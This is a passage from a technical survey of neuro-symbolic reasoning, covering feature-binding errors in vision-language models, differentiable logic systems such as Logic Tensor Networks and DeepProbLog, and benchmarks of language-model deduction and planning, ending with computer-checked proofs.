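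People make binding errors when they have to look quickly. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested whether models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet make them too. The models always found a green circle among red circles, however many there were. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. Only the second task requires combining colour with shape, so clutter alone cannot explain the drop. In a third task, the models described whole scenes and made the most errors when many objects shared features. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X.

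Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, examined the internal states of one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to see how it binds features when it succeeds. They gave it pictures of coloured shapes, with captions that left out one object. The model's middle layers represented the omitted object's position, and only later layers represented its colour and shape. The model seemed to compute the position first and then use it to look up the features.

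To test this, Assouel and colleagues edited the vectors the model uses to find image patches. They computed the average difference between the vectors at two positions, then added it to one object's patches and subtracted it from the other's. The model then reported the wrong object's colour, as expected if the position code does the binding, with efficacy scores of 93 to 99% when the edit was made in the layers that do the lookup. Weak position codes also explained part of the model's errors. On grids of sixteen objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects were distinct and 59% when they shared many features, which also made the position codes weaker. Substituting stronger codes raised accuracy on the similar objects from 59% to 70%.

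A position code of this kind works much like a name in logic because it picks out an object regardless of its appearance, as on(A, B) requires. However, the experiments cover only one fairly small model and still images of grids, and a position code alone cannot track a moving block.

A different remedy is to look at one object at a time. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to count objects. One wrote each object's coordinates, colour and shape before giving the number, and the other gave the number directly. Both learned from pictures with at most ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15, the copy that described each object first still counted well, while the other's accuracy fell as low as 0%. The training used generated examples of pointing for each task, which the researchers thought impractical for a broad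 range of tasks.

Just giving a model a way to point is less effective. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) let nine models place numbered tags on an image and look at the result before answering. On photographs of two to ten objects, tags helped four of the nine models, and the benefit was statistically clear for only one. Models that placed their tags inaccurately tended to do worse with tags than without them.

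### Where current models stand

Newer models have overcome some of the failures of 2024. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o did no better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. But when all the bars in a picture were vertical, Opus 4.8 reported a tilted one in about half of the trials, usually without deliberating first. GPT-5.5 made no such errors, but used far more reasoning on these trials.

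Rasheed and colleagues give a broader picture, here with scores for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of their six models on all three skills:

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D and across views | 89.6 | 94.1 |

Counting is a good test of the first step, since a wrong count often means a wrong list of entities. Jia and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 could count up to 3 dots with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 5 up to 20, and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 150. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the nine models gave the exact number between 11% and 52% of the time. For every 100 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash left about 15 untagged, tagged one twice, and placed 13 tags where there was no object. In a table of ground atoms, these errors would be missing rows, two names for one block, and rows for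 blocks that do not exist.

A model that detects everything visible in an image may still misjudge which objects exist. In *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a typical photograph shows five cats, one of which is the reflection of another. Lu and colleagues asked about seven questions per scene, such as how many cats are visible, how many exist, and how many appear both directly and in a mirror. The best of 40 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly for 13% of scenes, compared with 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 96% for people. Robots working at a table rarely encounter mirrors, but they also have to decide whether two appearances are the same object whenever something moves or the camera does.

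Models do even worse on tasks that require looking repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 such problems, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people solved 96.1%.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

When a system answers a question about an image wrongly, it may have misperceived the scene or misapplied the rule. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, found a way to tell these apart. They translated questions about photographs into first-order formulas. A network, the "visual oracle", scored the ground atoms, and fixed arithmetic did the rest. "Not" turns a score a into 1 − a, "and" multiplies scores, "for all" multiplies over all objects, and "there exists" becomes

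1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

In the table for the stack, the scores for something being on B are 0.96, 0.00 and 0.02. "Something is on B" therefore gets 1 − 0.04 × 1.00 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96, and clear(B) gets 0.04, close to the 0.05 that the table gives it directly. Every operation is differentiable, so errors in the final answer can train the oracle. (Training on answers alone can also give predicates wrong but consistent meanings.)

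The arithmetic has no learned parameters, so one can replace the oracle and measure the effect on accuracy. With objects and relations taken from human annotations, the system answered 96% of the questions in the GQA dataset correctly, and nearly all the remaining errors came from the annotations. With features from a standard detector of the time, it answered 52% correctly on a separate test set. Amizadeh and colleagues concluded that GQA mostly tested perception.

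They then tested two existing systems on the questions that their own had failed. The better one, LXMERT, answered 38% of these correctly from the same detector features. They interpreted this as reasoning making up for poor vision, but LXMERT may have partly guessed, since it scored 63% on yes-or-no questions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It may also have learned which answers are common, or the features may have held more information than the oracle extracted. The 96% result is also limited, because the system received the correct formula for each question and only had to check it in a known scene, which is the easiest kind of logical task.

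Dan made a similar substitution with today's models, replacing the images with text that gave the objects' ground coordinates and defined each relation. The same three models that had scored 76 to 86% from images then scored 99 to 100%. Their mistakes came from converting the picture into a layout. When asked to draw the scene from above, the models mostly got the order of depths right but made the scene too shallow. GPT-5.5's maps nearly copied the picture, whereas Opus 5.5 corrected about 60% of the distortion, roughly as much as human observers do.

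### How small errors add up

A rule often needs many atoms at once. Suppose that 20 ground atoms matter and that the valuation function gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that the whole state is right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one state in three contains an error. The twelve atoms of the three-block scene would all be right 78% of the time, and the 110 atoms of a ten-block scene only 11% of the time. To get all 110 right in nine scenes out of ten, each atom would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

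Real errors are not independent. If all 20 atoms always failed together, for instance because the lights went out, the state would be right 98% of the time. If no two ever failed together, each would make the state wrong in a different 2% of the scenes, so the state would be right only 60% of the time. Missing a block makes many atoms wrong at once, which is closer to the first case.

The system can also catch some errors by logic, since on(A, B) and on(B, A) cannot both be true. It seldom needs the whole table of atoms. Before lifting B, it only needs on(A, B) and on(C, B), which are both correct 96% of the time under the independence assumption.

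## Logical inference that can be trained by gradient descent

A valuation function may give on(A, B) the value 0.96, but an ordinary inference program takes only "true" or "false" as input. Rounding 0.96 to "true" lets the program run but keeps the detector from learning. Gradient descent trains a network by computing how the error in the final answer would change if each weight changed slightly. After a slight change, the value still rounds to "true", so the error stays the same and gradient descent does not adjust the detector's weights. *SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) calls this the "gradient gap" between perception and reasoning. Differentiable inference closes the gap by keeping the numbers and replacing the logical operations with smooth arithmetic.

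### Two steps of forward chaining

The arithmetic with which Amizadeh and colleagues checked formulas about photographs can also derive new facts. For truth values a and b between 0 and 1, "not a" is again 1 − a, and "a and b" is the product ab, the product conjunction. A soft disjunction makes "a or b" equal to a + b − ab, which is the same as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two rules define "above" for the stack of A on B on C, with the arrow standing for "if":

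above(x, z) ← on(x, z)
above(x, z) ← on(x, y) ∧ above(y, z)

Forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats. Suppose the valuation function gives on(A, B) = 0.96, on(B, C) = 0.91 and on(A, C) = 0.03.

1. In the first step, only the first rule has an effect, because no "above" facts exist yet. It gives above(A, B) = 0.96, above(B, C) = 0.91 and above(A, C) = 0.03.
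2. In the second step, the second rule tries every block as y between A and C. Only y = B contributes, with 0.96 × 0.91 ≈ 0.874. Soft disjunction with the earlier 0.03 gives above(A, C) = 1 − 0.97 × 0.126 ≈ 0.88.

If a, b and c are the values of on(A, B), on(B, C) and on(A, C), then the value of above(A, C) is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − ab). Its derivative with respect to a is (1 − c)b = 0.97 × 0.91 ≈ 0.88, so raising on(A, B) by 0.01 raises above(A, C) by about 0.009.

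Suppose bad light had lowered on(A, B) to 0.30 and therefore above(A, C) to 0.29, and above(A, C) is labeled true. The derivative for on(A, B) is still 0.88, but the one for on(B, C) is only 0.97 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29. Most of the correction goes to the weaker atom, on(A, B), and from there to the weights of the network that produced it, even though on(A, B) itself needs no label.

### Formulas as training targets

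*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses this arithmetic to learn what predicates mean. It represents each object as a vector and each predicate as a function, typically a network, that turns vectors into a truth value. A person writes formulas, and training adjusts these functions to make the formulas as true as possible. A labelled example is treated as another formula, such as on(A, B).

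Quantifiers need some care. If "for all" were a product, a property with truth value 0.98 for each of a hundred blocks would be only 0.13 true of all of them. Badreddine and colleagues instead use a kind of average:

∀: 1 − ( (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

The user chooses p. For three blocks with the values 1, 1 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.80 at p = 1 and 0.65 at p = 2, and it approaches the minimum, 0.4, as p grows. Raising p therefore makes the formula less tolerant of exceptions and concentrates training on them. "There exists" is computed with a similar average that approaches the maximum as p grows.

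These operations break some laws of logic. If on(A, B) has the value 0.5, then "A is on B or A is not on B" has the value 0.75, though it should be certain. Another example, adapted here to blocks, comes from Badreddine and colleagues. "For every block, if it is red, it is clear" and "every red block is clear" are equivalent in classical logic, but they can get different values here. Take one block that is not red and two red ones that are clear to degrees 0.7 and 0.8. With "if a then b" as 1 − a + ab and "every" as a plain average, the first version gets 0.83 because the block that is not red contributes a value of 1. The second averages only the red blocks and gets 0.75. With 98 blocks that are not red instead of one, the first version would get 0.995, even with the same two red blocks.

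Some operations also leave inputs without a gradient. If "and" is the product ab, the derivative with respect to a is b, so when both values are 0, neither gets a gradient. If "and" is the minimum, at most one input gets a gradient at a time, as *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out. For "if … then", *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) concluded that several popular definitions, including those named after Gödel and Goguen, won't work well with gradient descent. Badreddine and colleagues keep the product but first replace each value a by (1 − ε)a + ε, with a tiny ε, so that no factor is exactly 0. As a result, "a and true" no longer equals a exactly. *sLTN* (2026), a recent system in this line, has a separate component that assigns a numerical operation to each logical symbol.

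A more basic problem is that making formulas true differs from deriving what follows from them. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every world where the premises are true, whereas training finds a single assignment of truth values. Bianchi and Hitzler (2019), in *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, tested this on a family of 17 people. They supplied 22 parent facts and six axioms, including "a parent is an ancestor" and "if a is an ancestor of b, and b is a parent of c, then a is an ancestor of c". Among the ancestor pairs that take more than one step to derive, the best network found 22 but added 25 false ones.

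Adding two axioms, including "a parent of a parent is an ancestor", raised the score on these pairs from 0.62 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Forward chaining would have found every pair from the original axioms, so the two new axioms would have added nothing. Badreddine and colleagues later proposed testing consequences by refutation, which means searching for a counterexample that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. However, gradient descent may fail to find a counterexample that exists.

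### Degrees of truth and probabilities

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats a network's output, such as 0.96, as the probability that a ground atom is true. A person writes the logic program. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the possible worlds in which the program derives it. Training on correct conclusions adjusts the networks but not the rules.

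If the atoms are independent, above(A, C) again gets 0.88, because each atom appears only once in the calculation. The two approaches differ when an atom appears more than once. For the statement that A and B are both above C, the fuzzy product is 0.88 × 0.91 ≈ 0.80. But whenever A is on B and B is on C, both parts are true, so the probability is at least 0.96 × 0.91 ≈ 0.87. The fuzzy value is lower because it counts the doubt about on(B, C) twice. The fuzzy calculation can also count support twice. If the second step applied the first rule again and combined the result with the old value by soft disjunction, above(A, B) would rise from 0.96 to 0.998 without new evidence.

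Probabilities also make the gradient easy to interpret. The derivative with respect to on(A, B) is the probability of the conclusion if A is certainly on B, minus its probability if A is certainly not on B. For above(A, C), this is 0.91 − 0.03 = 0.88. The calculation is valid only if the atoms are independent, and a detector's errors often are not.

### Learning the rules

Inductive logic programming looks for rules that, together with known facts, derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette made this search differentiable in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). Their method, differentiable ILP, lists the candidate rules that fit a template, gives each a weight, and runs forward chaining on the weighted mixture.

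Suppose there are two candidates for the second rule for "above":

above(x, z) ← on(x, y) ∧ on(y, z)
above(x, z) ← on(y, x) ∧ on(z, y)

On the stack, the first candidate rule gives above(A, C) a value of 0.87, and the second, which reverses the direction, gives it almost 0. With equal weights, the mixture gives 0.44. If the training label for above(A, C) is true, gradient descent raises the first rule's weight and lowers the second's. Once the first rule has 88% of the weight, the mixture gives 0.77. After training, a person can read off the rule with the highest weight.

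Evans and Grefenstette described Logic Tensor Networks as "continuous abduction", which fills in missing truth values, whereas their own system, differentiable ILP, learns rules. Differentiable ILP allows only if-then rules without function symbols, while Logic Tensor Networks accept any first-order formula. The list of candidate rules in differentiable ILP also grows quickly. In a later comparison, the system ran out of memory on the property "this node has exactly two outgoing edges", which needs a helper predicate with three arguments.

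The Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoner connects forward chaining to images. Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, use a detector or slot attention to find the objects, and valuation functions to turn them into ground atoms. For a colour, the valuation function reads off the detector's probability. For closeby(x, y), it applies a learned function to the distance between the two centres. The reasoner multiplies the conditions of a rule and combines its instantiations x₁, x₂, … with a smooth maximum:

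γ log( exp(x₁/γ) + exp(x₂/γ) + … )

With γ = 0.1, the values 0.87 and 0.03 correctly give 0.87, but twenty instantiations with value 0 would give 0.30, so γ has to be small.

Shindo and colleagues tested the system on Kandinsky patterns, pictures of coloured shapes that follow a rule, such as "two pairs of objects with the same shape". It classified all test pictures correctly for four of the six patterns and at least 95% for the other two. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 100% on the training pictures but 51 to 57% on the test pictures.

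This comparison favours the reasoner, because Shindo and colleagues gave it the correct rules and trained its detector and spatial predicates separately on labelled data, whereas the image network had to find the pattern from examples. The experiment shows that forward chaining works on a detector's output, but the system did not learn any rules. The formulas allow both the rule weights and the detector to be trained, but Shindo and colleagues left this for future work. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) uses the same reasoner, still with predefined rules, to recommend actions.

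### Tables of predicates

Neural Logic Machines work without a list of candidate rules. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, store each predicate as a table with one dimension per argument. For m blocks, clear takes m numbers, on takes about m², and a predicate with three arguments about m³. Each layer computes new tables from old ones in three ways:

1. Expansion copies a table along a new dimension, so that clear(x) can be combined with on(x, y).
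2. Reduction removes a dimension by taking the maximum, for "there exists", or the minimum, for "for all".
3. A small network, the same for every tuple of objects, combines the values for that tuple, including those with the arguments in another order.

In the rule for clear blocks, reduction takes the highest value for anything being on B, which is 0.96. The small network then only has to learn to subtract this from 1.

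The best-known test was a blocks world in which the machine had to rearrange blocks to match a target. Its input consisted of comparisons between coordinates, such as whether one block was to the left of another, and not of pixels. Training began with two blocks and moved to larger problems as the machine passed exams. The results in 2019 were:

| Task | Sizes in training | Success with 10 objects | Success with 50 objects |
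|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 2 to 12 | 100% (12 moves on average) | 100% (84 moves) |
| Sorting numbers | 4 to 10 | 100% (8 swaps) | 100% (45 swaps) |

A memory network, which looks up stored facts without such tables, never solved the blocks world. It sorted 50 numbers in 90% of trials, averaging 987 swaps.

Success on 50 blocks after training on at most 12 is strong evidence that the machine had learned a rule with variables. But training was unreliable on the blocks world, where only four of ten runs passed the final exam. Every sorting run passed, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that sorting is easy when the input contains all the comparisons, because one can keep swapping pairs that are in the wrong order.

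The designs differ mainly in what people have to supply:

| Design | People supply | Training finds |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | Formulas and data about the objects | Meanings of the predicates |
| DeepProbLog | A logic program and correct conclusions | Networks that score ground atoms |
| Differentiable ILP | Facts, rule templates and examples | Which candidate rules to use |
| Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoner, as tested | Rules and labelled objects | The detector and some spatial predicates |
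| Neural Logic Machines | Tables of basic relations, with answers or rewards | Rules, stored in network weights |

### Rules from images

None of these systems learned predicates and rules together from images. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, without labels for what the images show. They replaced each number in standard rule-learning tasks with pictures of handwritten digits. The system still received facts such as "the digit in this picture is the successor of the digit in that one", but it had to discover which pictures show the same digit.

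A pre-trained network turns each picture into a vector, and a clustering module sorts the vectors into ten groups. The system then assigns pictures to the variables x, y and z, and lists which conditions hold for them. A second network learns which conditions predict the conclusion. The system learns the clusters and the rules together, and people can read the finished rules from the weights.

The system found complete rules for "predecessor", "odd", "even" and "less than". It failed on "fizz", which means divisible by three, because the rule needs four variables:

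fizz(x) ← fizz(y) ∧ succ(y, u) ∧ succ(u, v) ∧ succ(v, x)

The attempt to learn "Buzz" (multiples of five), which needs six variables, also failed. Differentiable ILP had solved both tasks when given symbols instead of pictures, because its hand-written templates narrow the search. GPT-5 found complete rules from the pictures even when Gao and colleagues replaced the names of the relations with random strings.

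In another experiment, the system received Kandinsky patterns without any named relations. Gao and colleagues cut out the objects by taking every non-grey area, and used 30 training pictures per pattern. In the best of ten runs, the system classified all test pictures correctly for "contains a red object" and "contains a triangle". On a harder pattern, where one pair of objects matches in shape and colour and another pair matches only in shape, it reached 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule it learned for this pattern was that two objects have the same shape and different colours, which describes only the second pair.

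The learned predicate is true whenever a picture contains an object from each of two clusters, for example triangles of one colour and triangles of another, so the network never compares the two objects. The general relation came from a language model, which described the clusters as "same shape, different colour". RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995 that uses no variables, scored 100%, 100% and 70% on the three patterns when given similar clusters. The experiment is therefore better evidence for learning useful groups of objects than for learning first-order rules.

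AbdAlmageed's SoftReason learns rules as soft mixtures and takes its predicate names from a knowledge graph. Each of its "composition channels" learns which relation to use between x and y and which between y and z. If both choices become definite, the channel is an ordinary rule with three variables. But the system averages over all candidates for y, so the value of a "there exists" statement falls as objects are added. On the stack, a channel that composes on with on would give above(A, C) a value of 0.50 instead of 0.87, and only 0.10 with twenty blocks on the table. This may do little harm when the system ranks possible answers, but it makes the values hard to interpret as truth values.

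A large pre-trained model can also search for the rules. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes first-order rules after seeing a few labelled examples. A Logic Tensor Network built from these rules tests them on the images, and the failures guide the model's next proposal. The system found valid Sudoku constraints from three examples, with digits, letters, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing as the symbols. The search for rules therefore no longer needs gradients, though the vision-language model may already have known the rules of Sudoku.

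*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) objects more generally that the vocabulary of neuro-symbolic systems for visual puzzles is "typically declared rather than discovered". These systems need annotations for their attributes or rules, so researchers can use them only where such annotations exist.

### The cost of variables

A rule with k variables has n^k instantiations over n objects. The second rule for "above" has three variables, so it has 27 instantiations for three blocks. A rule with four variables has 160,000 instantiations over 20 objects and 100 million over 100 objects. A system that computes all of them must usually also store intermediate values for the gradient. With 30 objects and 30 predicates, Bianchi and Hitzler measured training times of 14 seconds when the predicates had one argument, 150 seconds with two, and 6,500 seconds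 with three. Dong and colleagues say their tables are practical only for fewer than about 1,000 objects.

Helper predicates can reduce the number of instantiations, but a learner then has to invent them. For "fizz", one can define two(u, x) as two successor steps and three(y, x) as one step followed by two(u, x). The rule then becomes fizz(x) ← fizz(y) ∧ three(y, x). With 20 objects, each definition has 8,000 instantiations and the rule has 400, for a total of 16,400 instead of 160,000.

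Because most relations are false, a system can build a sparse reasoning graph of just the promising atoms and the rules that connect them. In a single tower of 20 blocks, for example, only 19 of the 400 "on" atoms are true, and only 17 of the 160,000 instantiations of on(x, y) ∧ on(y, z) ∧ on(z, w) have all three conditions true. But the system may drop an atom that the detector wrongly scored near 0. AbdAlmageed warns that such pruning can remove facts before the reasoner can use them. A dropped atom also gets no gradient to correct its score.

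Probabilistic inference can also be slow. Good algorithms avoid listing every possible world, but exact inference is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula, and every known method for counting them takes exponential time in the worst case.

DeepProbLog and related systems reduce the work by compiling the derivations into a circuit of additions and multiplications that never counts a world twice. For above(A, C), the circuit computes c + (1 − c)ab. The first term covers the worlds where A is on C, and the second covers the remaining worlds where A is on B and B is on C. Once the circuit exists, computing a probability and all its derivatives takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Networks can then train on thousands of images with the same circuit, as long as the rules and the number of objects don't change. For some programs, however, the circuit is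 exponentially large.

Approximate inference samples some of the worlds or keeps only the most probable derivations. Scallop, a successor to DeepProbLog, can do the latter. Keeping a single derivation gives above(A, C) a probability of 0.874 instead of 0.877, a negligible error, but on(A, C) no longer influences the result. If A rests on C and the detector missed it, training on this example cannot correct that mistake and will instead raise the probabilities of on(A, B) and on(B, C), which are both false.

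## Deduction and planning by language models in text

A language model can receive the facts about a scene as sentences, so it doesn't have to perceive the scene itself. Given "A is on B", "B is on C" and the rules for "above", it only has to work out that A is above C. The best models now do this almost perfectly on short problems. On long problems, their results depend heavily on whether another program checks their work.

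### How a deduction test is built

A language model asked whether robins can fly may answer from memory without using the premises. Test designers therefore prefer invented words or meaningless symbols. They also generate the problems by computer, so that they know the correct answers and can control the difficulty.

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, used Prolog, a programming language based on first-order logic. One of their problems has four rules. With invented words in place of its one-letter predicates, and the arrow again standing for "if", they are:

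wug(x, y) ← dax(y, x) ∧ fep(x)
dax(x, y) ← blick(x) ∧ tove(y)
tove(x) ← zup(x)
zup(x) ← lorp(x)

The facts are blick(o1), blick(o2), fep(o1) and lorp(o1), and the question is whether wug(o1, o2) follows. It does:

1. By the first rule, wug(o1, o2) needs dax(o2, o1) and fep(o1). The second of these is a fact.
2. By the second rule, dax(o2, o1) needs blick(o2), which is a fact, and tove(o1).
3. By the last two rules, tove(o1) needs zup(o1), which needs lorp(o1), a fact.

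The first rule swaps its arguments. A model that overlooked this would end up looking for lorp(o2) and wrongly answer "no".

The generator works backwards from wug(o1, o2). It creates a rule that would prove it, then rules for the conditions of that rule, and stops with facts at a chosen depth. The depth is the number of rules in the longest chain, here four. For a second question with the answer "no", the generator copies the facts for another pair of objects and changes one so that the proof fails. It then shuffles everything, and a Prolog interpreter confirms the answers.

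Designers can also add distractors, rules that mention the same predicates but don't change any answer. Difficulty also depends on the number of objects. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) points out that if a problem has only one object, a rule about all objects is no harder than a rule about that one.

### Accuracy on short and long proofs

The well-known older test sets PrOntoQA and FOLIO required at most five and seven reasoning steps, respectively. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,880 English problems with reasoning depths from 5 to 20 and up to 20 distractors. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.0% correctly and GPT-5.4 97.4%, while guessing among "true", "false" and "unknown" would give 33%. Adding 20 distractors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 98.1% to 96.4%, but lowered the smaller Qwen3-32B's from 76.7% to 50.4%. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4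 scored 60.3% overall.

Some errors came from using outside knowledge. One problem included the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the task was to decide whether it followed that no number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "true". That fact was not in the premises, so the right answer was "unknown".

These problems use only one-place predicates such as clear(x). *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) included relations, with formulas from the two-variable fragment of first-order logic. OpenAI's o3 (2025) picked the conclusions that followed from three to five premises in 98.8% of cases, and built a small counterexample for 98.7% of invalid arguments. The older GPT-4o scored 86.3% on the first task but 10.0% on the second, so it was probably not judging validity by looking for counterexamples. Replacing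 the English words with nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll made almost no difference across the ten models.

The Prolog problems are harder because they have relations, many variables and long proofs. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models; guessing would give 50%. For the last column, Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept the program at about 2,600 tokens and varied only the depth of the question.

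| Depth | Median number of rules | Accuracy | Accuracy with programs of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 2 | 3 | 99% | 83% |
| 4 | 9 | 98% | 77% |
| 6 | 23 | 90% | 77% |
| 8 | 51 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 95 | 70% | 68% |

Longer programs and deeper questions both reduce accuracy. At depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact in the list, the longer list alone lowered accuracy by 13 points.

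GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models in the study, stayed accurate up to depth 16, but its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did as well up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. Both models date from April 2026 and already have successors. As the problems grew, most models answered more often that the query was unprovable, whether or not it was. SWI-Prolog, an ordinary Prolog interpreter, solved even the largest problems in half a second.

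At depth 22, the proof for a typical program has to use about 2,400 rules, because most rules have several conditions, which makes the proof branch. If a model applied each rule correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, only 9% of its proofs would have no mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens per problem on average, or about eight per rule. That is too few to write out the proof, and the theorems on transformers suggest that a network of fixed depth needs written steps for long serial computations.

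A single chain without branches is much easier. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open models of modest size on rules of the form "if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2". Most models stayed close to 100% accuracy on chains of 128 steps. These rules have no variables, and only one rule applies at each step.

The same models did badly when a premise contradicted the chain. Islam and colleagues counted only "indeterminate" as correct, and models without reasoning training almost never gave that answer. However, the prompt included no instructions for handling contradictions. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer.

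Another kind of test uses zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house with which pet and drink. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that on ZebraLogic, a popular collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.5% of the puzzles with three houses and three attributes and 10% of those with four of each. Newer collections are harder. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) added 400 larger puzzles, the smallest of which have seven houses and five attributes and allow about 3 × 10^18 arrangements. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) found that adding five useless clues lowered o3-mini's success on one puzzle size by about 15 points. On *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of difficult logic problems in Chinese, seven recent models scored between 44.6% and 77.6%.

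### Planning from a written description

Planning adds change over time. PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, describes a problem in two files. The domain file lists the predicates and the actions, such as the Move action for blocks, with each action's preconditions and effects. The task file lists the objects, the ground atoms that are true at the start, and the goal. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

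Until recently, language models failed at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models the domain and task files as text, without tools, for 360 new tasks in eight domains. A separate program checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a disguised version of the tasks, random strings replaced all names of actions, predicates and objects.

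| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Disguising the names makes no difference to a classical planner, which doesn't use their meanings. It still hurt the language models, but the best one solved only 6% fewer tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including the blocks world, from their structure alone, but never recognised the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, so recognising a familiar domain cannot explain most of its success.

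Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 blocks-world tasks, which had up to 477 blocks, and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 29. Gemini often put every block on the table first and then built the target stacks. This method works for any number of blocks and needs little search, but its plans are longer than necessary. The tasks suited such methods because any valid plan counted. In a domain with planetary rovers, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 tasks and Gemini solved 16. Corrêa and colleagues add that planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan and use far less computing power.

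All these results assume complete and correct files, which a robot with a camera usually does not have.

### Proofs that a computer checks

AI systems now solve major open problems in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Quanta Magazine. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and verify it.

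In OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the collection of Lean files, one of the main theorems has roughly this form:

∀ν > 0 ∃u₀ ∃f ¬∃u Solution(ν, u₀, f, u)

For every positive viscosity ν, there are a smooth initial flow u₀ and a smooth outside force f for which no smooth flow u with bounded energy solves the equations for all time.

Lean's core, a fairly small program called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and axioms, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If "Solution" accidentally included an impossible condition, no u would satisfy it, and the theorem would be trivially true. The kernel's check also doesn't establish who deserves credit.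 Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the problem after learning of a method he was using with Levent Alpöge, an accusation OpenAI denies.

The letters u₀, f and u stand for functions. In first-order logic about points in space, variables stand only for points, so one cannot say "there is a flow". Lean uses a richer logic, called dependent type theory, that also allows quantifiers over functions, sets and relations. With such quantifiers, unlike in first-order logic, "on" alone is enough to define "above" for towers of every height:

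above(x, y) ↔ ∀R ((R is transitive and contains "on") → R(x, y))

One can often get back to first-order logic by treating functions and relations as objects. Set theory does this, and its usual axioms are first-order. But proofs in that form quickly become cumbersome.

Until very recently, writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*), but AI systems have removed much of that labour. Because a proof checker catches their mistakes, these systems can make many on the way to a correct proof, whereas a single unnoticed mistake can ruin an answer to a Prolog problem.

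### Reasoning in words or calling a solver

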